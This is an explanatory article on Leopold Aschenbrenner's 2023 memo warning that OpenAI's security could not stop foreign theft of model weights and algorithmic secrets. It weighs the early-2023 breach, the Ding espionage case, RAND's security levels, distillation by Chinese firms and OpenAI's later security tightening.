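# Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 security memo to the OpenAI board

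## The 2023 breach and the order of events

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo arguing that the company could not keep foreign governments from stealing its most valuable secrets. He later gave it to members of the board. He says he then received a formal reprimand, and in April 2024 OpenAI fired him, accusing him of leaking. Neither side has published the memo. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Aschenbrenner's June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. The rest comes from a July 2024 New York Times report and OpenAI's reply to it.

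The security memo is often confused with another document Aschenbrenner wrote. Around autumn 2023, he wrote brainstorming notes on the safety and security measures OpenAI would need in future, and sent them to three researchers outside the company for comments. OpenAI treated those notes, the preparedness document, as the leak. The security memo was about the company's defences at the time, and Aschenbrenner describes sharing it only with people inside OpenAI and on its board. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, a news report on the interview, distinguishes the two documents. DailyAI's *OpenAI data breach* confuses them, reporting that the memo itself went to "reputable experts outside the company", which would make it a leak.

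### The team and the board

Aschenbrenner was born in Germany and graduated from Columbia University at 19 as valedictorian. He then worked at the Future Fund, a charitable foundation funded by Sam Bankman-Fried. The foundation collapsed in November 2022 along with FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. According to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...* (Goldman, 2025), he joined OpenAI's new Superalignment team "just months" later.

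OpenAI announced that team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Its task was to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI was steering its existing models largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. That works only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Aschenbrenner gave Patel the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code which no rater can follow. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher, test it rigorously, and then use a great deal of computing power to run it on the rest of the problem. OpenAI gave the effort four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the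 chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In May 2024, after both men had left, Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research.

The announcement does not mention any role for the team in protecting the company's networks. That was the job of Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security. Aschenbrenner seems to have written the memo as a worried colleague from another department, which may have affected how it was received.

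Aschenbrenner took the memo to an unusual board. OpenAI was a nonprofit with a for-profit business attached, and the law professors Fan and Nguyen note that the stated reason for this structure was concern over AI safety. *Non-profit motives*, a press article from November 2023, explained that while directors of an ordinary company answer to its investors, OpenAI's directors were required by its charter to represent the interests of "humanity". This was meant to let the company resist investors who might prefer a quick profit to safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people). The directors decided when OpenAI had reached AGI. A majority of them could add or remove members, and they answered to nobody else. Until November 2023 there were six: the cofounders Sam Altman (also the chief executive), Greg Brockman and Sutskever,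 and three independent members, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The board was an obvious place for an employee to go if he thought management was neglecting a danger to the company's mission, though it meant bypassing his managers, two of whom were directors.

### The early-2023 breach

The New York Times revealed in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. The Times attributed this account to two unnamed people who knew of the incident. Other papers reprinted the article, and the fullest copy is the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

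Going by that description, the thief did not get the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which amount to the finished product. But researchers' discussions of how a new system works can contain algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished methods for building better models or for training them with less computing power. The Times does not say how much valuable information the forum held.

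Executives told the board about the breach, and told staff at an all-hands meeting in the San Francisco office in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or other law enforcement, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known links to a foreign state and that the theft therefore did not threaten national security. They may well have been right, but by not reporting the theft they lost an outside check on their judgement. Some employees worried that if a lone hacker could get in, China could too, and the episode caused a split inside the company over how seriously it took security.

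Some later accounts date the breach to April. Newser, for example, reports that the hacker gained access to the discussions "in April 2023". The Times puts the break-in "early" in the year and dates only the staff meeting to April. The error moves the breach to about the time Aschenbrenner arrived at OpenAI, which makes it easier to assume that the breach led him to go to the board.

### Which incident sent the memo to the board?

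Aschenbrenner told Patel that he wrote the memo in 2023 and showed it to a few colleagues and "a couple of members of leadership", who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later "a major security incident occurred", which he did not identify. The incident prompted him to share the memo with a couple of board members, and within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy about it.

The Times reported that Aschenbrenner had "alluded to the breach" on a podcast and that he sent his memo to the board "after the breach". OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, appeared to accept that he had been talking about the breach. She objected to his descriptions of the company's security and of this incident in particular, which she said OpenAI had "addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's copy of the article.

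If she is right about the date, the breach was over before Aschenbrenner was hired, and the usual account must be wrong. The incident he described came some weeks after his internal memo, which he wrote when he was already on the staff, so it cannot have been this breach.

Many readers will never have seen this difficulty. The Star, a Malaysian paper, ran a copy of the same article, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, that lacks both Bourgeois's sentence about the breach and the remark that executives informed the board. The Times probably added both after first publication, since an editor trimming for length would be unlikely to cut only those two passages.

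No published account gives the day Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI, but two clues narrow it down. OpenAI's announcement of 5 July 2023 lists him among its contributors, so he had joined by then. He also told Patel that when he left he was "right before my cliff". The cliff is the minimum period that technology companies commonly require new staff to work before they receive any of their promised equity. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut that period for new hires to six months in April 2025, from the 12 months usual in the industry. If he was just short of 12 months when he left in April 2024, he had started in April 2023 at the earliest.

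The clues suggest slightly different start dates for Aschenbrenner. "Right before" suggests spring. Patel said, and Aschenbrenner did not correct him, that the Superalignment team "had just started" when Aschenbrenner came. That sounds more like summer, though the team may have existed for a while before OpenAI announced it. Either way, Aschenbrenner arrived after the break-in, and OpenAI's statement holds up reasonably well. He may have arrived just in time for the April staff meeting.

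There are a few ways to fit all this together, and each has a price.

Perhaps there were two incidents, and Aschenbrenner meant a later one, between the late spring and the end of 2023, that OpenAI has never disclosed and no journalist has described. In that case, the Times matched his remark to the wrong event, and OpenAI's reply, though true, rebutted something he had not said. A second incident is a lot to assume on his word alone, but OpenAI kept the early-2023 breach out of the news for more than a year, so the lack of any report about another is only weak evidence against it.

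He may instead have meant the early-2023 breach and described it loosely. He might have learned of it only after writing the memo, or new facts about it might have come out later that year. "Occurred" would be a careless word for either, but he was speaking off the cuff, months after the event. However, this reading makes him vague about the key step in his account, and it would mean he rushed to warn directors after a breach they already knew about.

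Another possibility, though hard to believe, is that OpenAI has the dates wrong and he was at the company when the hacker got in. He would have had to write the memo in the first weeks of 2023 or earlier, which conflicts with his own statement that he wrote it in 2023 and had still not reached his vesting cliff in April 2024.

According to a footnote in Patel's transcript, the item formerly linked from the mention of the major security incident "was not the major security incident Leopold was referring to". The footnote does not identify the item, so the question remains open. If the item was a report of the early-2023 breach, then that breach and the incident Aschenbrenner meant were separate. But the interview came out a month before the Times article, so if the link was there from the start, it must have led to something else.

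It seems most likely that there were two separate incidents, mainly because this would be consistent with both Aschenbrenner's sequence of events and OpenAI's dates, but the conclusion is tentative. The Times's phrase "after the breach" would also be accurate, since the memo came after the early-2023 breach. That breach may have been on Aschenbrenner's mind as he wrote, without prompting him to go to the board.

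### Timeline

No published account names the board members who received the memo or dates it more closely than 2023. If Aschenbrenner shared it before the board dismissed and then reinstated Altman that November, the recipients were among the six directors listed above. The memo may have come before or after the preparedness document.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | A hacker takes details of OpenAI's technology from an internal forum | Documented: the Times, from two unnamed people; OpenAI acknowledges the incident |
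| April 2023 | Executives tell the staff | Documented: the Times, from the same two people |
| Between about April and 5 July 2023 | Aschenbrenner joins OpenAI | Inferred from the cliff and the team's announcement |
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI announces the Superalignment team | Documented: OpenAI |
| About September 2023 | Aschenbrenner writes the preparedness document | His account ("a couple of months after" the announcement); month inferred |
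| 2023, after he joined | He shows the security memo to colleagues and some leaders | His account; place in the order inferred |
| A few weeks after that | A "major security incident" | His account alone |
| Soon after the incident | A couple of board members receive the memo | His account; the Times also reports that the memo went to the board |
| April 2024 | OpenAI fires Aschenbrenner | Documented: Goldman; first reported by Woo and Palazzolo |
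| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves the Superalignment team | Documented: Goldman, citing Bloomberg |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner describes the memo in public | Documented: Patel |
| July 2024 | The Times reports the early-2023 breach | Documented: Honolulu Star-Advertiser copy |

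## What the memo argued

Only two short descriptions of the memo's contents are public. Aschenbrenner told Patel in 2024 that it was about OpenAI's security, which he thought "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. That phrase may not appear in the memo. The New York Times, in the article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted, wrote that the memo argued OpenAI was doing too little to keep "the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries" from taking its secrets. The Times does not say whether its reporters read the memo. Neither description includes the memo's evidence or recommendations.

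The memo's reasoning has to be inferred from the Patel interview and *Lock Down the Labs*, both published in June 2024. *Lock Down the Labs* is a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner's series of essays on the future of AI. Both sources came after the memo and concern all the leading American labs, so the memo may have made a different case. It must have used different evidence, because his two main examples, a Google DeepMind document and the indictment of a Google engineer, date from 2024.

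### Stolen weights

A model's weights take enormous amounts of money and computing power to produce, but they fit in a single large file that costs almost nothing to copy. The copy works as well as the original. Aschenbrenner compares stealing the weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model.

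Thieves would still need chips to run what they stole. Patel pointed out that export controls leave China with somewhat different hardware, so its engineers would probably have to rewrite software first. Aschenbrenner did not answer this directly, though he expects China to be able to build a big computing cluster of its own. The rewriting would probably be a small nuisance compared with the work the theft saves.

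He conceded that weights did not matter much yet. Stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's main model at the time, would not have given China the recipe for its successor. Daniela Amodei, president of the rival company Anthropic, similarly told the Times that her company's latest model would probably not do great harm in someone else's hands.

Aschenbrenner most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. Whoever had the stolen model could run many copies of it to design better models, which would then design still better ones, a process known as an intelligence explosion. A country far behind could catch up almost at once, and it and its rival would then both be tempted to skip safety work to stay ahead.

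Aschenbrenner argued that a company should start protecting its model weights before they become valuable, because the protection takes years to build. Security that can withstand a government needs new hardware and differently designed data centres, and engineers have to test these, find the flaws and try again. He expected AGI in about 2027, so he wanted the work to start at once.

Others give similar lead times. The talk *Security* describes a task force of about 40 people trying to make "security level 5" possible for American labs within three years. This is the top level on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, and the one needed to protect against the most capable governments. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that reaching it could take five years of research and development. By that estimate, a lab that wanted to be ready for AGI in 2027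 should have started in 2022. If AGI came later, the lab would have more time, but it would still have to start years before the need was obvious.

### Algorithmic secrets

Aschenbrenner thought it was more urgent to protect algorithmic secrets than the models themselves. Each model is soon replaced by a better one, but a good training method can be used in every model that follows. Methods that the labs were developing in 2024 might be used to build AGI, and if a lab waited until 2027 to protect them, its rivals would already have them. He also thought secrecy had only recently begun to matter. The leading labs used to publish their methods, which is why so many companies could build decent models. Now that the leading labs had stopped publishing, he expected them to pull far ahead unless their methods leaked.

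He quantifies the loss by estimating how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed for the same result. He puts the gain at half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten), so a lead of *t* years in methods is worth 10^(0.5*t*) times the computing power. A RAND report on protecting these methods gives a slightly slower rate for language models from 2012 to 2023, with the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halving about every eight months.

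| Lead in methods | Value at Aschenbrenner's rate | Value at RAND's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.2 times the computing power | 2.8 times |
| 2 years | 10 times | 8 times |
| 3 years | 32 times | 23 times |
| 4 years | 100 times | 64 times |

If an American lab trained a model on 100,000 chips, a rival three years behind in methods would need about 3.2 million of the same chips to match it, at the rate of progress Aschenbrenner estimates. A rival that stole the methods would need only 100,000. Aschenbrenner guesses that export controls make computing power about three times as expensive for Chinese labs, so a leak of one year's progress would roughly cancel the controls' effect.

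He thought even this could understate the damage. Labs were running short of internet text to train on, a limit he calls the data wall, and were looking for ways to let models learn from their own practice instead. A country without such a method could not get past the data wall, however many chips it had.

The multiplication is right, but the result depends on the length of the lead, which Aschenbrenner mostly assumes. The historical rate covers years when labs published nearly everything, so it measures how fast the whole field improved, not how much of the improvement one country can keep to itself. With a lead of seven months, which Just Security gives as the average gap between American and Chinese models since 2023, the formula yields a factor of only about two.

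The value of a single theft also fades. The thief catches up at first, then falls behind again unless it can invent at the same pace or keep stealing. By this reasoning, a spy who stays in place for years is worth far more than a single breach of a company forum, like the one in early 2023.

### The evidence from Google

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that theft would be easy was Google, which he thought probably had the best security of any AI lab. If Google was vulnerable, a startup like OpenAI was presumably more vulnerable.

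His first piece of evidence was the original version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, which grades the protection of model weights from 0 to 4. Aschenbrenner said that Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, admitted to being at level 0. The framework labels level 0 "Status quo" and lists ordinary industry controls beside it, such as multi-factor authentication and test attacks, but it never says that DeepMind is at that level. His reading is a natural one, and a critical forum post, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, interprets the label the same way, though its author had assumed Google was at level 2 or 3. But "status quo" might also mean the usual practice in the industry. Level 1 on Google's scale is roughly level 3 of 5 on RAND's, so level 0 could include fairly solid defences. The scale also covers only weights, and Aschenbrenner was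 more worried about secrets.

The other example was Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer indicted in March 2024. Aschenbrenner told Patel that all Ding had to do was copy AI code into Apple Notes and export it as a PDF. Prosecutors described the same method to the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. Ding took more than two thousand pages between about May 2022 and April 2023, the US Department of Justice reported in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage...* (2026). The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. The department does not mention any model weights in the material he took.

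In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires the thief to intend or know that a foreign government will benefit. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. He wrote that the evidence "merely suggested" that Ding had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

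On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, MLex reported in October in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

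The Ding case supports Aschenbrenner's view that secrets were easy to steal from a well-defended company. Ding, an insider, copied them for most of a year with an app that comes on every Mac. Aschenbrenner also presented the case as probably a small, visible part of much wider Chinese espionage, but it no longer supports that view of who is stealing, because the court found that Ding acted for his own profit. A government could still presumably bribe or threaten an employee into doing the same thing.

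### Could China work it out anyway?

Patel doubted that secrecy would achieve much even if the labs managed it. If the next big idea is simple enough to fit on the back of a napkin, he asked, why wouldn't Chinese researchers think of it themselves? And if it depends on the intuition of someone like Alec Radford, a star OpenAI researcher, what is there to copy? Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning they can use it but could not easily write it down.

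Aschenbrenner answered that there are several layers: the basic approach, which is quick to explain, then many details that a lab has to get right, and finally the engineering skill needed for very large training runs. He agreed that the engineering skill was closer to tacit knowledge and said China would figure it out. Patel asked why China could figure that out but not the new training method. Aschenbrenner said, "I don't know," and turned to the history of the atomic bomb.

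The details in the middle are his best answer, though he did not develop it. A lab might run hundreds of failed experiments to find a setting that takes one line to write down, which makes the setting easy to steal and slow to rediscover. He usefully compared this with trading firms. People in that business told him they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet the firms keep such advantages for years.

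People can also take tacit knowledge with them when they change employers. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, emailed nearly everyone named on the paper for Google's Gemini model to offer them senior jobs. This is hearsay, and recruiting is legal, but if the story is true, better network security would not stop such recruiting.

In the bomb story, Enrico Fermi took measurements in 1940 suggesting that graphite could slow neutrons well enough to be useful for a bomb project. Leo Szilard begged him to keep the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper but agreed. A few months later the German physicist Walther Bothe got the same measurement wrong. He had no published figure to check it against, and the German project chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner calls this the wrong turn that doomed the project. If he is right, secrecy can help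 even when any good laboratory could measure the secret number. But secrecy helped in this case because the other side made a mistake, which nobody can plan on.

Patel also told a story about the atomic bomb from Richard Rhodes, whose book is Aschenbrenner's source too. A Soviet scientist told Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, that the American design was not the best one, and Beria ordered him to copy it anyway. Patel argued that the Soviets could have built a bomb without the stolen design, and that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. The story also suggests that governments with good scientists still steal because they want what they know will work, as Beria did.

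By the end of the exchange, Aschenbrenner was defending a smaller claim. He had said that China would be stuck without the new method, but now he argued that a two-year delay "makes all the difference" and that even six months would matter a great deal. That may be true during an intelligence explosion, when a few months could bring years of progress. Otherwise, six months is worth less than a doubling of computing power. He made a good case for protecting the secrets, but a weak one that this would keep China out of the race.

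In Senate testimony, Helen Toner (2026), an OpenAI director in 2023, took a position between the two men. She warned against assuming that Chinese advances rest only on theft, because Chinese researchers are "genuinely innovative". She also said American companies remain vulnerable to hackers and insiders who could steal their algorithmic secrets.

### What he wanted done, and the cost

Aschenbrenner first proposed fairly ordinary steps. He wanted labs to copy the practices of secretive hedge funds, or to guard their research as Google guards customer data. Thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, but he estimated that only dozens at any one lab needed the details of a given breakthrough. A lab could vet those people and monitor them closely. He thought this would probably be enough to protect against everyday economic espionage.

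Stopping an all-out effort by Chinese intelligence would take far more, and he did not believe that companies could do it without the government. The measures in *Situational Awareness* include:

- data centres with no connection to outside networks and the physical security of a military base, for running models as well as training them
- new kinds of hardware encryption, and close scrutiny of everyone who supplies the hardware
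- offices built like the sealed rooms where US officials handle classified material
- security clearances, integrity tests and constant monitoring for researchers, who would also have less freedom to leave
- approval from several people before anyone runs any code
- strict limits on outside software
- regular test attacks by the National Security Agency or a similar body

Aschenbrenner accepts that security slows research. A lab that gave up 10% of its speed might lose ground to its American competitors, so none wants to go first. If all the American labs did so, he argues, the country would keep 90% of its progress as an advantage over China instead of none. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly states that its recommended security levels will do little good unless the whole field adopts them. Google also advises against the higher levels for models that could greatly assist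 cyberattacks, partly because those levels would hinder innovation.

The 10% slowdown is only an illustration, and the real one could be much larger. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that security of this kind would slow both safety and capabilities research "a lot". Aschenbrenner's calculation also leaves out China's own progress. Suppose that Chinese labs, without stealing anything, improve their methods 80% as fast as American labs. The American lead then grows at 20% of the American rate of improvement. A 10% slowdown cuts that growth in half, and a 20% slowdown ends it. Accepting a slowdown can still be better than letting China steal everything, but the benefit is much smaller than the difference between 90 and zero in his calculation.

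Another of Aschenbrenner's reasons for starting early is that he expects the government to demand a crackdown eventually, and thinks labs would lose less time by tightening security in stages than all at once in an emergency. This is persuasive if the crackdown is coming anyway, but a lab with doubts about that would lose time now to avoid a later delay that may never happen.

The loss of openness is harder to measure. The US government normally gives security clearances only to citizens, while AI labs hire worldwide. Policy researchers told the Times that shutting out foreign talent could seriously hold back American AI. Researchers would also find it harder to get criticism from outside their own team. Aschenbrenner himself had been free to send the preparedness document to three outside researchers, but he would probably have needed permission under the rules he proposed.

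## Whether OpenAI's security was too weak to stop a foreign state

Bourgeois disputed Aschenbrenner's description of OpenAI's security, but neither she nor Matt Knight, the head of security, claimed in the Times article that the company could keep a foreign intelligence service out. OpenAI and Aschenbrenner therefore disagree less than they seem to.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI can fairly say the early-2023 breach did limited damage, since the hacker seemed to be a private individual and never reached the systems that hold the models. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser article, Knight said OpenAI had begun investing in security "years before ChatGPT", which came out in November 2022. State hackers had breached much bigger companies. A month before the article appeared, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified in Washington about how Chinese hackers had used Microsoft's systems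 to attack federal networks.

Federal and California law also forbid OpenAI from barring people from jobs because of their nationality. Even if this were legal, excluding Chinese researchers would hurt the company a great deal, since by some measures China produces almost half of the world's top AI researchers. Knight said OpenAI needed "the best and brightest minds" and accepted that this brought some risks. He was right about hiring, but an employer can still limit which files each employee can open and watch for unusual copying. Those controls are more important because the law prevents OpenAI from screening people by nationality.

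In 2024 OpenAI could also argue that a thief would not get anything very dangerous. Studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found that AI was not significantly more dangerous than a search engine. Anthropic's Daniela Amodei also thought the theft of her company's latest model would not be very dangerous, though she said it might help a bad actor "down the road".

That view was reasonable at the time but soon began to look dated. Three months later, former OpenAI engineer William Saunders told a Senate subcommittee that the company's new o1 model was the first to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat (Saunders 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*).

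It does not hold for the best models of 2026. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the computer's browser opened a file. OpenAI tries to prevent misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what it does, and restricting who can use its most advanced hacking abilities. Someone who stole the weights could train away the refusals, and would run the model on machines that OpenAI cannot monitor.

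### Could a state have stolen the secrets in 2023?

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from leading AI companies, about how to protect model weights. Its researchers collected 38 ways to steal the weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
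|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, fairly frequent software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
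| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no link to outside networks, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

RAND concluded that level 5 security, which would stop a leading government that made stealing a company's models a top priority, was "currently not possible". If so, Aschenbrenner was right about OpenAI in 2023, but the same was true of every other AI company. OpenAI probably fell short of level 4 as well, since that level can require changes to how data centres are set up, but RAND did not grade individual companies.

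The top of the scale is based on opinion, and RAND's experts disagreed about it. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They agreed much more about the lower levels and the danger from insiders.

RAND's conclusion also helps OpenAI, because a company isn't negligent for failing to do something impossible. Aschenbrenner called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient", which is fair only if the company neglected things it could have done. The best public evidence that it did is the testimony of Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years. He said there were "long periods of time" when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He gave no dates, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in March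 2023 and he had left by September 2024, so some of those periods probably fell in or near 2023.

If Saunders is right, OpenAI was below level 3 at those times, and a foreign government would have needed only to bribe or threaten one of hundreds of engineers, or take over one engineer's laptop. Saunders is a critic who resigned because he had lost faith in the company, and he did not describe the vulnerabilities in enough detail for anyone to check. But he was describing what he himself could have done. His account is also plausible given industry practice. According to the talk *Security*, given after RAND's report came out, AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines, which falls short even of level 2.

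The early-2023 breach also suggests that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop a foreign state, because the hacker seemed to be a private individual, a much weaker attacker. OpenAI's executives found this reassuring, which was reasonable when judging the harm but not the defences. In OpenAI's favour, the hacker reached a discussion forum, which any sensible company guards less tightly than its models.

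However, some of the algorithmic secrets were likely to be on the forum. RAND's 2024 scale covers only weights, which are easier to protect. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a company can slow a theft by limiting how much data leaves the building, but a training method may fit in one message. A follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found 44 ways for such methods to leak, including casual conversation and screens that visitors can see. The experts consulted for the study thought that attackers at every level, from amateurs to leading states, could easily exploit employees and careless procedures.

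Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most leading AI companies may already take the basic precautions, and that a company can also guard against insiders and organised criminals without changing drastically. To stop a capable state, it might have to move its research into shielded rooms, vet staff to government standards, restrict their travel and get help from the government. Aschenbrenner proposed similar measures in 2024.

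A capable state could very probably have stolen OpenAI's methods in 2023, and probably its weights too. Saunders's evidence suggests that OpenAI had also left some ordinary security problems unfixed, but no public evidence shows how its security compared with its rivals'.

### Did states try?

At least one group that seems to be based in China has tried to hack OpenAI employees, though the known attempt came after the memo. In May 2024 an outside source warned OpenAI that the group, known as SweetSpecter, was sending malicious emails to some of its employees, according to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024). The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file called "some problems.zip". An employee who opened the contents would have seen a list of plausible error messages while the file installed a program in the background that let the group run commands on the computer, take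 screenshots and copy data.

OpenAI reported that its existing controls had kept the emails out of employees' corporate inboxes. SweetSpecter also wrote to personal addresses, and OpenAI was less clear about what happened to those messages. The company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that it linked to the group. Their users had asked about software flaws and requested help with code, but in OpenAI's view they learned nothing they could not have found elsewhere.

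OpenAI called SweetSpecter "suspected China-based" and did not say that the group worked for the Chinese government. Its earlier known targets were political organisations in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, which looks more like espionage than ordinary crime. The failed attack is only slight evidence in OpenAI's favour, because malicious emails are among the most common forms of attack, email filters belong to RAND's level 2, and a state that badly wanted the weights would have better methods.

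OpenAI wrote in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* that it defends itself every day against "sophisticated cyber threat actors with strategic aims". This sounds like a description of states, although OpenAI does not name any. The company and Aschenbrenner therefore seem to agree that states are a real threat.

No foreign government is publicly confirmed to have stolen weights or training methods from OpenAI. RAND knew of one or arguably two leading models that had leaked, from Meta and the French company Mistral, but did not link either leak to a state. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nothing happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states, and skilled intruders usually stay inside a network for years before anyone notices. A company that finds an intruder may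 also keep it from the public, as OpenAI did in 2023.

### Did China need to steal?

Aschenbrenner had said that China would be stuck without the American labs' new methods, especially a way for models to learn from their own practice. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model built on such a method and trained to reason at length before answering.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that did about as well as o1 on many tests, and published its weights and a paper explaining the method. The model attempts mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. In one experiment DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples of reasoning, and its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%.

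A Chinese company had a working version of the method four months after OpenAI showed that one existed, and then gave it away, which weakens the claim that China would be stuck. It also fits Patel's suspicion that the next big idea might be simple enough for Chinese researchers to think of themselves. Secrecy may still have given OpenAI some extra time before September 2024, but no security department could have stopped every competitor from learning that the approach worked once OpenAI announced o1.

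SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using ChatGPT's output to train R1. In this technique, called distillation, a developer trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers to many questions. DeepSeek's researchers later denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so anyone copying its answers would have missed most of the steps that led to them. Distillation could have improved R1 or made it cheaper to train, but it does not explain how DeepSeek got the method.

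The accusations have grown since. In February 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through networks of fraudulent accounts. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the largest operation, by MiniMax, involved more than 13 million exchanges, and that OpenAI made similar accusations to American lawmakers that month. In September, American security agencies said that six Chinese companies had been distilling models on a large scale since at least late 2024, according to OffSeq's *US says Chinese firms extracted billions of tokens from frontier AI models* (2026). Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write.

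If the accusations are true, Chinese developers have relied on American work more than their published papers suggest. But distillation differs from the theft that Aschenbrenner says his memo warned about. The copier uses a service that the American company sells to the public, and gets neither the weights nor the training method. Locked rooms and security clearances would not stop this, though limits on suspicious accounts might. Just Security notes that outsiders cannot easily measure how much a given distillation campaign improves the copier's model, and that the gain probably varies with the skill being copied and the laboratory copying it.

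Chinese models have stayed only months behind American ones. In July 2026 Alibaba published test results in which its Qwen3.8 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and trailed only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the startup Moonshot AI made similar claims for Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Such comparisons leave out American companies' unreleased models. By early August OpenAI was already testing Astra, which was much better than GPT-5.6 at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the American lead was probably longer than these results suggest.

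Chinese laboratories may still have stolen methods without being detected, and the gap might be wider if they had not. But Aschenbrenner originally claimed that China would fall far behind unless it stole methods, and the public evidence suggests that it has stayed within months through a combination of its own research, published methods and distillation. His fallback argument, that even a six-month lead could be decisive once AI does most AI research, could still be right because R1 does not test it.

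### What OpenAI has changed

In 2024, the year after the memo, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to consider how it should handle the risks of future technology. One member was Paul Nakasone, a retired general who also joined OpenAI's board and who knew from leading the National Security Agency how states steal secrets. The committee now oversees decisions on safeguards for the company's most capable models, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

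In July 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people close to the company, that OpenAI had further tightened its control of sensitive information and was vetting staff more carefully. OpenAI had been strengthening security since 2024 but sped up after DeepSeek released its model in January, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. McKay reports in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that OpenAI put fingerprint scanners in its offices, moved some of its technology to computers that never connect to the internet, and adopted a policy called "information tenting", under which far fewer employees could see sensitive algorithms or discuss projects in shared spaces.

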